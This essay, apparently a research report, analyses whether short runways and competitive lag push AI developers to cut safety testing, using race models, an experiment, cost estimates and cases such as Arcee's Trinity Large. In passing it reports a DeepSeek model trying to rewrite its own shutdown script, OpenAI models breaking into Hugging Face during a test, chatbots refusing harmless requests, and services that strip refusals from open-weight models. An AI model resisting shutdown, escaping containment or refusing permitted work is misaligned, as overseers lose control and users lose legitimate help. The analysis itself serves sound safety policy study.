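Investors will also fund a company that puts safety in its name. Safe Superintelligence raised $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an amount only the data company Databricks matched. When Sutskever and his co-founders announced the company, they said its business model would shield safety from short-term commercial pressure. But investors may have been paying more for Sutskever's reputation as a researcher than for the company's caution, and an unknown founder with four months of cash could hardly get the same terms.

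Some safety-related skills bring in revenue. In *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar*, Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) found that the founders they interviewed saw the public alarm over AI in September 2026 mainly as a cybersecurity problem. The founders expected cyber-defence tools to become a major business for OpenAI and Anthropic. It is easier for an investor to value a product that finds flaws in customers' software than the weeks a developer spends checking whether its own model would help an attacker.

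Large companies invest for different reasons than venture funds. Huxiu's *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026) attributes 87.9% of the value of US venture deals in AI to corporate investors, a figure that probably includes the full value of any deal a corporation joined. Nvidia alone invested more than $40 billion in AI companies in the first four months of the year. A chipmaker or cloud provider also profits when a startup spends the money on its products, so it can accept a lower return on the shares. It gains when developers train and release more models, so it has little reason to slow them down, but it also has a reputation to protect. Impink (2024), one of the researchers behind the startup survey, noted that a startup with a biased product may put an established partner at risk, and that startups have no spare resources to pay for ethical measures themselves. A rich partner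 could press a startup to take those measures and pay for them.

A government or state-owned fund may invest because it wants a national alternative to foreign models. It might then wait longer for a profit, though a government anxious to catch up could be as impatient as any venture fund. A large customer that pays in advance can also extend a developer's runway without taking a share of the company, and can make its own tests a condition of the contract.

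Founders can also try to use the company's legal form to protect cautious decisions. In the United States, the directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic took this form, and later gave a trust whose members own no shares in the company the power to elect most of its board. These arrangements make it easier for directors to defend a delay that costs shareholders money. But the company must still pay salaries during the delay, and if it has only two months of cash, it must find investors who will buy shares on those terms.

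## Whether being behind makes a developer less careful

Investors judge a developer partly by comparing it with its competitors, so its market position, as well as its bank balance, may affect how careful it is. A company that is behind could cut safety tests to catch up, or it could conclude that it has already lost and has little reason to hurry. Economists and political scientists have built several mathematical models of this choice, and one experiment has put people in a simple version of it.

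### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams never finish, so their precautions don't affect the outcome.

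A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it minds losing as much as a disaster.

How much the teams cut safety depends on what they know. Suppose first that they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one of n teams lowers its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s·e more to it than losing. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and that win is now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects balance when s = µ/(en), so every team chooses that level, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

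If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take fewer precautions. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each sets its safety at half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety of 0.25, and a team with 1.5 chooses 0.75. The stronger team still wins, by 0.75 to 0.25 after subtracting safety from capability, so the weaker team's carelessness does no harm.

If developers know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.2 ahead. If it sets its safety above 0.2, the runner-up can overtake it by dropping nearly all of its own precautions, so the leader stays at 0.2 and the chance of a disaster is 80%. With a lead of 1 or more, it can be completely safe.

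The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of a disaster when µ is 2 and the enmity is 1:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows all of them | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, as does more knowledge of teams' capabilities. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking. If µ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, is 10, the chance of a disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

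In this model, the laggard cuts more corners on safety, but the leader causes the disaster. The leader takes the most risk when a competitor is close behind, and a competitor far behind has no effect on it.

The model has no variable for money, but a company's finances can affect its enmity, which measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster. If a company will close unless it wins, and its founders care only about the company, losing is about as bad for them as a disaster, so their enmity is near 1. A company that could lose and try again next year has a lower enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but when capabilities are public, the limit on the leader's safety depends only on the runner-up's enmity. If the leader is 0.4 ahead, its safety can be at most 0.8 when the runner-up's enmity is 0.5, but only 0.4 when it is 1. A desperate runner-up would therefore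 raise the chance of a disaster from 20% to 60%, even if the leader had plenty of cash.

### When the weaker team can win

The best-placed team in a real race sometimes loses. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add luck to the model and apply it to two states developing a dangerous military technology. They call a race decisive if a small advantage almost guarantees victory. In a less decisive race, the weaker side wins fairly often, so its carelessness can do real damage.

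Adding luck also changes the effect of information. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so publishing capabilities usually makes the race safer than keeping them private. AI developers publish benchmark results, so they know roughly how capable their competitors' released models are, but not how capable the unreleased ones are.

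The loser's precautions may matter too, because many companies' AI models are in use at the same time and any of them could cause a disaster. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models this by letting the least careful player determine the risk for everyone. A player that is more careful than the least careful one weakens its own product without reducing the risk, so it relaxes its precautions to match. In equilibrium, all the players are equally careless, and how careless they are depends on whichever player most values winning compared with avoiding a catastrophe. On this model, one desperate company could set the level of precaution for a whole industry if its product were powerful enough to cause the catastrophe.

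Polborn also finds that recklessness is at its worst with two players and falls as more join, because a small loosening of restrictions is then less likely to change who wins. But this holds only if the prize is fairly small. Let π be the gain from winning rather than losing, measured in units where a catastrophe is worse than losing by 1. Polborn's equilibrium condition implies that with N players the pressure to loosen is proportional to

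(N − 1)π / [N(N + π)]

Adding a third player lowers this if π is less than 1 and raises it if π is more than 1. A company that will go bankrupt if it loses has little more to lose from a catastrophe, so if it cares only about its own money, its π is very large. A market with many such companies could therefore be more reckless than a market with only two.

### Careful only if the others are

Askell and colleagues make a similar argument without a formal model. They believe that many AI companies would prefer to keep risk close to the level that is best for society, but that competition gives each a reason to be less careful. This makes safety a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all were careful, but each hesitates to be careful alone.

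"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" lists five conditions that make cooperation easier. It helps when companies trust one another, gain a lot if all of them are careful, and lose a lot if none are. It also helps when a company gains little by skimping while the others are careful, and loses little by being careful while the others skimp.

A shortage of cash makes the last condition harder to meet. Suppose a developer earns 10 if it and its competitor both test their models, 9 if it alone skips the tests, 6 if both skip them, and 4 if it alone tests. It should test if it thinks the competitor is at least 67% likely to do the same. If testing alone would bankrupt the developer, and it earned 0 instead of 4, it would have to be 86% sure. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a poor company could want to cooperate as much as a rich one and still be the first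 to skip the tests.

Askell and colleagues add that AI development may be a race without a finish line, in which companies try to stay ahead. In such a race, the further ahead the front-runner is, the less reason it has to give up safety for speed. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result for a race with a finish line.

### Splitting the money among more companies

Of the race models, only *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) deals directly with resources. In its model, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and each divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI leads to a catastrophe. If the same total is split among more companies, more of it goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

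Giving each company more money always brings AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that its effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on how many companies are competing. Below a critical number of companies, building AGI is worth it for them on average, even allowing for the danger. Extra money can then make AGI safer, because companies have enough to pay for both speed and safety. Above that number, the effect on risk reverses, and companies race even though building AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an interview published by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

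This gives some support to the idea that poor companies are more dangerous, but only in a market with few competitors. In a crowded market, the model implies that more money would increase the danger. The result also concerns how much money companies in the market have in general, so it doesn't show how one poor company would behave among rich ones, which is the usual situation of a small developer.

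Polborn helped develop both of these models, which reach different conclusions about whether more competitors are dangerous because they make different assumptions about safety. In the earlier model, restraint only reduces a company's competitive strength, while companies in the later one have to pay for safety out of a limited budget. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that adding labs makes each one race harder if the industry's total danger at a given level of effort stays the same. If each new lab adds its own danger, each may slow down a little, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

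Gan also estimates that one careful lab can achieve only part of what a common rule would. In the main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A rule followed by all three would stretch this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. The 75% is an assumption borrowed from another group's scenario, so the size of the fall is only illustrative. If a single lab follows the rule, its competitors slow down only partly.

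### When slowing down is stable

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down voluntarily.

Each company can develop at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed, g, which is less than 1. Development is safe as long as the more capable company stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster could happen at any moment and would permanently end both companies' profits. A company's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at a rate β as its competitor's does.

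What the companies do depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises how dangerous it is to race from the edge of safety:

- If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing isn't.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and constant racing isn't.

The term 1 − g is the extra speed a company gains by racing. When both companies race, their profits grow at the rate α − β, and when only one does, its profit grows at the rate α. In the middle range, racing together isn't worth the danger, but neither company wants to slow down while the other keeps going. Each therefore races or paces to match what it expects the other to do. If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1.

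In the pacing equilibrium, a company that is behind always races, but this adds no danger because the risk depends only on the leader's capability. The leader may wait for the laggard to catch up, after which both advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. But if the leader's capability is already too far beyond what safety knowledge can handle, it would lose too much by waiting, so it races on.

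Racing costs nothing in this model, so no company can run out of money. The nearest thing to a short runway is impatience, since a company that may close in four months has little reason to care about its profits in five years. Fudenberg and Koh find that impatience favours racing when the danger grows with the distance beyond safety. When the danger is the same at any distance, impatience doesn't change which outcomes are stable. Both companies in the model are equally patient, so it doesn't cover cases where one is more impatient than the other.

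Secrecy also makes pacing harder. If companies hide new models for a while, one can build a larger lead before the other notices. In the middle range, pacing may then last only if the delay is short enough.

### A race between volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simulated AI race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either a safe move, which took them one step forward, or an unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps. The unsafe move also earned 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who went further won 100 points, and tied players won 50 each.

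A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe move, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a player in the 60% group who chose the unsafe move in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, to predict unsafe moves, and it did not. They added the 10% group after seeing how the first players behaved, and players in that group do seem to have been less careful. One caption in the paper states the opposite, but the regressions and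 effect sizes support this reading.

The finding in the title comes from an analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance. Their regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In the most detailed one, each step a player was ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of an unsafe move, so players who were behind played unsafe more often. This applied only when both players had made a safe move in the previous round. The effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant without a control for each player's opening move (p = 0.113). In simpler regressions, which assumed that position had the same effect after every combination of moves, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafe.

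The other player's last move predicted unsafe moves better than position did. In the simpler regressions, an unsafe move by one player more than doubled the odds that the other would make one in the next round. This link was less clear in the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, which gives each pair its own starting tendency. In that regression, the p-value was 0.057 for the opponent's last move and 0.064 for position.

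Race winners had played unsafe more often than losers, but the rules guarantee this, because both players in a pair play the same number of rounds and only unsafe moves bring extra progress.

The same arithmetic makes the effect of position hard to interpret. A player could be behind only by having made fewer unsafe moves than the opponent, so whoever was behind had been the more careful player so far. If that player then switched to unsafe moves, they might have feared losing, but they might also have been retaliating. The loser also faced no setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the extra points from unsafe moves at no risk. That incentive may be the most realistic part of the design, since a judgment-proof company is in much the same position, but it is unrelated to wanting to catch up.

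### Being behind without being poor

None of this evidence isolates the effect of a cash shortage. Everyone in the experiment started in the same position, had the same moves available and could stay until the end. In the race models, teams differ in capability or in how badly they want to win, but none of them is running out of money.

The race models apply as much to a rich company that is behind, such as xAI, as to a poor one. Under the earlier condition for skipping a test, being behind matters only if it changes how a delay affects the company's chance of survival.

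An experiment could fairly easily separate the effect of being behind from the effect of being short of money. Each player would start with some money, lose part of it every round and drop out when it ran out. The researchers would randomly assign starting money and positions, so that some players were behind but rich and others were ahead but poor. If poor players chose unsafe moves more often than rich players in the same position, the shortage of money would be the likely cause. Until someone runs such an experiment, the evidence that being behind makes people careless is weak, and evidence that being poor does so has to come from elsewhere.

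### Laggards that stop racing

There is also a good argument that a company far behind will be no threat, because it will give up. If it has almost no chance of winning, it gains almost nothing by taking a risk to go faster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that economists were already studying how laggards become discouraged in models of research races in the 1980s.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that being behind can make a competitor more careful or less careful. In their model, two states compete over a dangerous technology and can use it before they know how to make it safe. A laggard with little capability holds back unless it catches up with the leader. So does a more capable laggard, if the two states are only moderately hostile. But if they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it gambles on using the unsafe technology, and the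 risk to both states falls if it catches up.

As its money runs out, a company probably becomes more desperate not to lose but less able to gamble on a new model. A developer with four months of cash, for example, may be unable to pay for another training run. Companies that drop out of the race still have safety problems, though. Character.AI had millions of users to look after when it stopped training its own foundation models.

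A lagging developer can also copy the leader, by building on an open-weight model or by distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Copying gives it less reason to take risks to go faster, because the leader has already done the hardest work. Gan finds that if every lab published its discoveries immediately, they would all slow down to the pace that a common rule would set, because none of them could get ahead.

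Real copying is slower and less complete, which could make things worse. A laggard that copies most of the leader's work stays close behind it. If being first is still worth something, the leader may then cut its precautions, as a small lead makes it do in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The leader might therefore shorten its tests even if the copier is in no hurry.

Most small developers also compete with one another. Arcee, Reflection AI and Poolside all had far less money than OpenAI and were betting on the same demand for American open-weight models. Such a company may have given up on catching the frontier but still be desperate to release its model a month before a similar-sized rival. If the race models are right that close competitors cut the most corners on safety, small developers' caution may depend more on how close they are to one another than on their distance from the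 frontier.

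## How safety staff, tests and time before release are cut

Safety work is an obvious thing to cut for a developer that wants to release its model a month before a rival. However, it includes quite different tasks, and skipping some of them saves almost no time.

### What each job takes

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could give serious help with something like a cyberattack or a biological weapon. In the simplest kind, testers ask the model questions and mark the answers, which costs very little. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) used this format to study whether emotional wording sways models' decisions, and its 16,564 prompts to eight models cost $5.35 in total.

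Tests of agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, cost far more. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, spent about $40,000 running nine models through nine such tests once, or roughly $4,400 per model. Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so tests must be repeated to get a reliable result. Running each test eight times would cost about $36,000 per model. These tests measure general ability, but a test of whether an agent can break into a computer network works in much the same way.

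The hardest tasks are the most expensive, because a model that is failing keeps trying. Testing nine models on the 341 mathematics tasks in *AutoformBench* (2026) cost $125,606, and over half of that went on the 125 tasks that at most one model could solve. Dangerous-capability evaluations probably have the same problem, since developers mainly want to know whether a model fails at the hardest tasks. Test materials can be expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that a harder hacking test would require unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty of them would cost $1–2 million.

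Attempts to break the guardrails mostly take people's time. OpenAI reported that more than 400 outside experts spent over 5,000 hours testing GPT-5, according to The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026). Arcee AI has only 30 people, according to AI Beat's *Trinity Large Thinking* (2026). Its chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, said in Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models* that 13 people worked every day on Trinity Large, the open-weight model on which the company bet most of its money. Those 13 would have needed almost ten weeks of full-time work to do 5,000 hours of testing.

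Outside testing delays the release more than anything else on the list. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, testers should get at least 20 business days for most models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers often get much less, and that Anthropic gave them only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, testers can find obvious weaknesses but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. The developer also has to set up secure access and assign someone to deal with the testers.

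Refusal training is part of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. It uses chips and engineers that could instead make the model better at writing code, and losing that improvement is its main drawback for the developer. Too much refusal training also makes a model refuse harmless requests, which customers notice quickly.

The cost of monitoring grows with use. The Decoder reports that a preview of Trinity Large processed 3.37 trillion tokens (pieces of words) in its first two months on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many developers' models. A small model that could serve as a filter costs about $0.04 per million tokens at the prices in *The Paradox of Robustness*, so screening all that text would have cost about $135,000. Someone also has to read what the filter flags. If the average request was 10,000 tokens long and the filter flagged one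 request in 100,000, there would be about 3,400 to read. At ten minutes each, that would have taken one and a half full-time reviewers for the two months. OpenRouter's *Trinity Large Preview* page lists the model as free, so users there paid nothing toward these costs.

Security protects the model's weights and customers' data, and it also has to contain the model during tests. Axios reported that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, during a safety test. A company that tests for hacking ability therefore needs an isolated environment, which a small developer may have to build from scratch.

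Incident response means having someone ready at any hour to act when a model causes harm. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post day and night takes at least five people once you allow for holidays.

### The same team in a small company and a large one

A given safety test takes about as long to design at a developer with 30 employees as at one with 3,000, so the smaller developer needs a larger share of its staff to do the same work. The table shows what share of the staff each job would take up.

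| | 30 employees | 300 employees | 3,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-person safety team | 33% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| One post staffed day and night (five people) | 17% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| One contact for outside testers | 3.3% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

If each person costs $300,000 a year, a ten-person team adds $250,000 a month to the burn rate. That would shorten the runway of the developer in the earlier example from eight months to just under seven.

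Even the leading laboratories employ few people in these roles. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* cites Olson's count of about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. OpenAI had about 200 of the safety staff, and xAI had two or three.

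The same share of a 30-person company is one person, who would need nearly three years to do 5,000 hours of testing. The count is rough because it doesn't define a safety job. It would be even less reliable at a small company, where one engineer may work on both coding ability and refusals. There seems to be no comparable count for small developers.

The price of computing is rising, but it is less of an obstacle to testing than that rise suggests. Trinity Large cost Arcee $20 million, including salaries and data, and eight repeats of the nine agent tests would have added less than 0.2% to the bill. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* plausibly argues that costs are shutting out universities and independent testers, but it also describes evaluation as a rounding error for models that cost $50–100 million to train. A company that can pay for a large training run can usually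 pay to run the tests. It is more likely to lack people who know which tests to run and what to do about the results.

A small company can also reasonably skip the most expensive tests if its model does no better on cheaper tests than an older model that others have studied thoroughly.

### What goes first

A company taking risks to survive has the most reason to drop tests that customers wouldn't miss, so it will probably cut dangerous-capability evaluations and outside testing first. Either could also produce a result that stops the release. The company is likely to reduce attempts to break the guardrails next, perhaps to an afternoon of testing by its own staff. Refusal training will usually survive in a reduced form, because a chatbot that insults customers is hard to sell. Security and incident response will probably last longest at a company that runs its own service, since a leak of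 customer data could ruin it.

One release by the French developer Mistral, which had far more money than Arcee but far less than OpenAI, fits this pattern. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that studies general-purpose models, examined the company's public statements about Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025. It found no results from risk evaluations, no outside testers and no threshold at which a risk would delay a release. It did find measures to protect the weights from theft, and signs that some customers had tried the model before its launch.

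Mistral may have run tests that it never published. It said it was committed to testing whether its models could produce child abuse material, but gave no results. It released a small model in March and this one in May, and hinted that a large one would follow within weeks. A 20-day outside test of each model would have taken about half of the two months between the first two releases.

### A model released as a preview

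Testing usually comes last, so delays at any earlier stage reduce the time left for it. If a developer plans 20 days of tests and training runs ten days late, it must either delay the release or halve the testing time. A competitor's launch or a meeting with investors can make the release very hard to delay.

Arcee's leaders were unusually open about their deadline. They decided in July 2025 to build Trinity Large, and told Interconnects that they committed 65–70% of the company's capital to it and largely stopped looking for revenue. Atkins said they aimed for January 2026 partly because nobody could know what competitors would release in the following three months. Arcee AI's *The Trinity Manifesto* publicly promised the January date while the model was still training.

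Training of Arcee's Trinity Large began with about ten days of instability. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) says the team made six changes at once because they had very little time, and then had no time to find out which of them had worked. The team had also used most of their time on the chips for the main training run, so they kept post-training short and called the result a "preliminary release".

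Arcee met its release date by releasing this version as Trinity-Large-Preview, with a month of training left. The model card, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview*, reports scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, science and mathematics, but no safety tests. The evaluation section of the technical report, which followed in February, covers only ability and speed.

In this case, a deadline clearly shortened post-training, the stage that includes refusal training. The case is weaker evidence that safety tests were cut, because Sirovatka and colleagues don't say they had planned any. Arcee may have tested the model without publishing the results, or it may have judged the model too weak to be dangerous. That judgment would have been reasonable for the preview, which did worse on two of the four benchmarks than Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model Meta had released nine months earlier.

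That view would have been less reasonable for the model that Arcee was about to make from the preview. The preview scored 24% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students. Atkins said that the version still in training was scoring in the mid-eighties. A developer that releases a preview and then an improved model therefore has two models to test, and results from the first may be of little use in judging the second.

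A serious problem would also have been expensive to fix. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the price *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* uses for an older chip, Arcee's 2,048 chips would cost about $3.4 million for four weeks. If the $20 million was 65–70% of its capital, the company had about $9–11 million left. Keeping the chips available for repairs during a 20-day outside test would have used a third or more of that. Arcee wrote of the project that "we don't have infinite retries". OpenAI can afford more retries. It scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns in September 2026, according to Smith (2026), *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch*.

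But rich companies also publish safety reports late or not at all, so a missing report is poor evidence that a company was short of money. In the same month, a watchdog called the Midas Project said that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to and might have broken a California law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 leading agents from companies valued at over $1 billion, found that developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no outside testing for 23 (University of Cambridge, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*).

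Some young companies do publish how they assess their models. Thinking Machines Lab, an American startup that began with far more money than Arcee, released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the company assessed Inkling and argues for releasing models in stages, each time choosing the most open option that the evidence supports. This approach requires time between stages, which a company with four months of cash may not have.

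### Why haste matters more with open weights

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can repair it or switch it off after release. Suppose a month of testing would find a dangerous flaw that users would otherwise find two months after release. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, skipping the test exposes the public for two months. If the weights are open, the exposure lasts until people stop using the model, which might take two years. The test then prevents about twelve times as much exposure, at the same cost to the developer.

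The word "preview" is misleading for an open-weight model because people can still download the weights after the preview ends. No company has offered Arcee AI's *Trinity Large Preview* through OpenRouter since 30 May 2026, but its weights are still available. In September, a Hugging Face account that wasn't Arcee's held a copy.

Open weights also change which safety work matters most. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further and remove its refusals. VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look* reported that Arcee also released a raw checkpoint, a version saved partway through training with no instruction training. Researchers value such checkpoints because they show what a model learned before anyone shaped its behaviour. But this checkpoint has no refusal training, so spending extra weeks on the finished model's refusals would not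 have protected anyone from misuse of the raw one.

The developer of an open-weight model protects against misuse mainly by deciding whether to release the weights, and it can decide well only if it knows what the model could do in the wrong hands. Dangerous-capability evaluations are therefore the most important safety check for these models, but they are also among the first that a hurried company would drop. Testers should also try training the model further, because other people will do so after release. Charnock and colleagues consider access for this kind of testing especially valuable when users can modify the model.

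DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, adopted a policy in December 2026 that requires a second approval before anyone can download a model it has approved for its own servers, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). To decide, DeepSeek will compare the model with the strongest one that people can already download and with leading closed models.

A small developer could copy the first comparison cheaply. If a freely available model can already do everything the developer's model can, releasing the new one adds little danger. But each developer can go slightly beyond the last, so a series of small steps could lead to a dangerous model without any company thinking it had taken a large risk.

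### How far borrowed tools help

Small companies can afford much of the equipment for safety work because it is free or cheap to borrow. Public test suites are the easiest to use. HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, measures how often a model complies with them. Stanford CRFM says that disclosing a set of HarmBench scores, for example, would have earned Mistral a point for risk evaluation. At the prices above, running such a test costs too little for lack of money to justify skipping it.

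These suites mostly cover known dangers in short conversations. They may leave out the most dangerous questions, since publishing them could help an attacker. A developer can also train on a public test, by accident or on purpose, and get a high score that means little. Researchers have found ways to shrink agent tests by a factor of only two to three and a half, and question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 or more. But the smaller question-and-answer tests are designed to preserve the ranking of models and can easily miss rare failures. If a model gives dangerous help once in 1,000 requests, a test of 100 requests has less than a 10% chance of catching it.

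Free filter models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, can block harmful requests and answers on a developer's own servers. ChinaTechNews described a test by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without filters.

Government testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, have expertise and secure facilities that a 30-person company can't match. But they have limited staff and will probably spend most of their time on the most capable models. They can test an open-weight model without the developer's involvement, but only after it has been released. Testing before release is voluntary for developers, so a company in a hurry can skip it.

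A company can also rely on another developer's safety work by building on an open-weight model that the developer has already tested. The new product starts with the original model's refusals and published test results. But further training can weaken those refusals, even when nobody intends it to. Leon Staufer, who led the AI Agent Index, warned that tests of the underlying model can miss behaviour that comes from an agent's tools and memory. A developer that trains its own model from scratch, as Arcee did, has no earlier test results to rely on.

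With these tools, a basic safety programme could cost a small developer about $236,000, or about 1.2% of what Trinity Large cost. That would cover two staff for three months at $300,000 a year each ($150,000), repeated agent tests ($36,000), and 500 hours of outside attempts to break the guardrails at $100 an hour ($50,000). The salary and hourly rate are guesses, and the total leaves out monitoring and the cost of a delay.

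The company could avoid some of the delay by testing before training ends. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, wants outside testing during training anyway, because a dangerous model could cause harm before its release. The raw checkpoint that Arcee published came after 10 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens in its 33-day training run, so testers could have started about two weeks before the run finished. They would still have had to repeat the most important tests on the final model, because post-training can add abilities the checkpoint lacked.

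## Selling a model as less restricted

Customers can tell when a model lacks guardrails, and some prefer it that way. This makes guardrails different from most safety work that a hurried developer might cut. A developer whose model is neither the most capable nor the cheapest can still offer one that answers questions the leading models refuse.

The leading laboratories lose little by ignoring people who want a less restricted model. If one user in 200 disliked refusals enough to switch, a company with 500 million users would lose 2.5 million of them, and it might lose more if the news reported that its model had helped a criminal. But those 2.5 million people could sustain a small company. If one in 50 of them paid $18 a month, the price GeekWire reported for the chatbot service Venice in 2025, they would bring in $10.8 million a year.

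Weaker guardrails also cost very little to offer. Venice runs other developers' open-weight models and instructs them to "speak freely and reduce concerns about offending people". Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, finds and removes the mechanisms that produce refusals in open-weight models. It sold a version of GLM-5.3 within about a month of the model's release by the Chinese developer Z.ai, according to *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026).

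Nous Research, another American startup, retrains other developers' models on its own data. Its largest Hermes 4 model took 71,616 chip-hours to train on Nvidia B200s, according to *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025). At a guessed price of $4 per chip-hour, the training cost about $286,000, or 1.4% of what Arcee spent on Trinity Large. Most of that went toward teaching the model to reason. A developer that trains a model from scratch can even save money by selling it as less restricted, because it can skip much of the refusal training.

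A low refusal rate may get a small company noticed, but it will not keep competitors away for long, because they can copy the offer just as cheaply. Unbottled.ai's *Uncensored AI Chat*, for example, promises "No refusals" and a choice of 128 models, 15 of them uncensored, and the site describes its team as small.

### Four products under one label

Companies use words like "uncensored" and "unfiltered" to mean at least four things: fewer needless refusals, political frankness, sexual content, and help with dangerous tasks. Only the last is directly relevant to catastrophic risk.

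Needless refusals annoy users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. The same month, Isackson (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, described asking Google's Gemini in French about a Russian journalist's remarks on unrest in Paris after a football match, and being refused. Google tightened the Gemini app's filters in August, and users then reported that it had blocked a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (The AI Downside, 2026) reports that the app's average rating fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed. Annoyed users are the most likely to write reviews, so the drop probably exaggerates how many people minded.

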